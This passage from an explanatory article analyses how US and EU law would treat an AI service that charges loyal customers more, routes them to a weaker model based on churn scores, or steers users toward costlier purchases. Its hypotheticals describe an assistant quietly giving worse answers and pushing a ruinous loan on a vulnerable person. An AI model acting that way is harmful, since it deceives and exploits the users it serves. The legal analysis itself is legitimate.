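The city's ban would make Maya's $25 price illegal even if the company told her about it. The ban was awaiting the mayor's signature as of 14 November and would take effect a year after becoming law. Companies could still give loyalty programme members discounts based on past purchases, provided they don't combine the purchase data with other personal data. A business could therefore reward Maya for what she has already spent, but it couldn't use a software prediction that she will stay to raise her price.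 She could also ask the business which personal data it had considered in setting her price, and how.

None of this would help with the weaker answer, because the city's ban covers different prices for the same goods or services. The state's does too, according to Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026). Maya's lawyer could argue that paying $20 for a worse service amounts to paying more, but the company could reply that a different model is a different service. These rules also wouldn't cover an assistant that steers a rich user to a $601 seat if the airline charges everyone $601 for it.

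New York came close to making companies warn users that information from generative AI may be inaccurate, but Governor Hochul vetoed the bill on 20 November (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). She said the bill was too inflexible and might conflict with constitutional protection of free speech. The warning would have made no difference to Maya, because her neighbour would have seen the same one.

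### Discrimination law

Discrimination law can cover bad service as well as high prices, and a company can't avoid it by posting a notice. But it protects only certain traits. Section 1981, an 1866 federal law, bars racial discrimination in contracts, including the benefits a customer gets from one, so it could cover a subscription. The customer must show that the company discriminated intentionally and would have treated them differently if they were of another race. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination by race, religion and national origin in hotels, restaurants, theatres and similar places, but it probably doesn't apply to a chatbot.

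California's Unruh Act covers every kind of business and more traits, including sex and disability, but it doesn't stop businesses from treating people differently based on wealth. In 1991 the state's supreme court allowed a landlord to turn away tenants whose income was below a fixed multiple of the rent.

These laws would not help Maya if the company treated her worse because she was unlikely to leave, since churn risk isn't a protected trait. They are also poorly suited to the differences found between demographic groups, because a company probably doesn't intend its assistant to give worse answers to people who write in broken English. European law is stricter. Its rules on race and sex in the supply of services also forbid indirect discrimination, in which a neutral practice disadvantages one group without good reason.

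### European rules

If Maya lived in Berlin, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would cover both the higher price and the weaker answer, because it governs how companies use personal data for any purpose. The company would have to tell her why it was using her data and have a legal basis for doing so. She could ask for a copy of her churn score, which she couldn't do under New York's disclosure law. If the company justified the scoring by its "legitimate interests", she could object, and it would have to stop unless it had compelling reasons to continue.

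The GDPR has a stricter rule for decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such decisions only in limited circumstances, such as when the person explicitly agrees, and must usually let that person request human review. European regulators have said a personalised price could count as a significant effect if it was high enough to keep someone from using a service. An extra $5 a month almost certainly wouldn't count, and one poor answer about tax probably wouldn't either.

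The EU's Consumer Rights Directive has a narrower rule, which requires online sellers to tell buyers if automated decision-making has personalised the price. As with New York's notice, the seller doesn't have to say whether the price is higher or which data it used. The rule doesn't apply to the quality of an answer.

Hiding that an answer is weaker could still break the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. It forbids companies from leaving out important information that an average customer needs to make a purchasing decision, which can include whether to keep a subscription. EU law also requires digital services to perform as well as customers can reasonably expect. Maya could rely on this rule if the smaller model fell below that standard, even if her neighbour got the same model. If both models met the standard, the rule wouldn't entitle her to the better one.

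ChatGPT will soon face another rule because it was designated under the Digital Services Act in August 2026. The main duties begin four months after a company is notified, so around the end of December. Very large search engines that recommend content must then offer at least one version of their recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling. For a user like Alex, that could mean flight suggestions that ignore his finances. It is unclear how far this duty applies to an assistant's ordinary answers, and it may not stop a router from using a churn score.

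The EU's AI Act contains the clearest case in which disclosure is no defence. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation", if this seriously distorts their behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban probably wouldn't cover Maya's missed tax relief, because the company took advantage of her loyalty, which isn't a vulnerability under the Act. It might well cover an assistant that pushed a ruinous payday loan on someone who couldn't pay the rent, even if the assistant labelled the loan "Sponsored".
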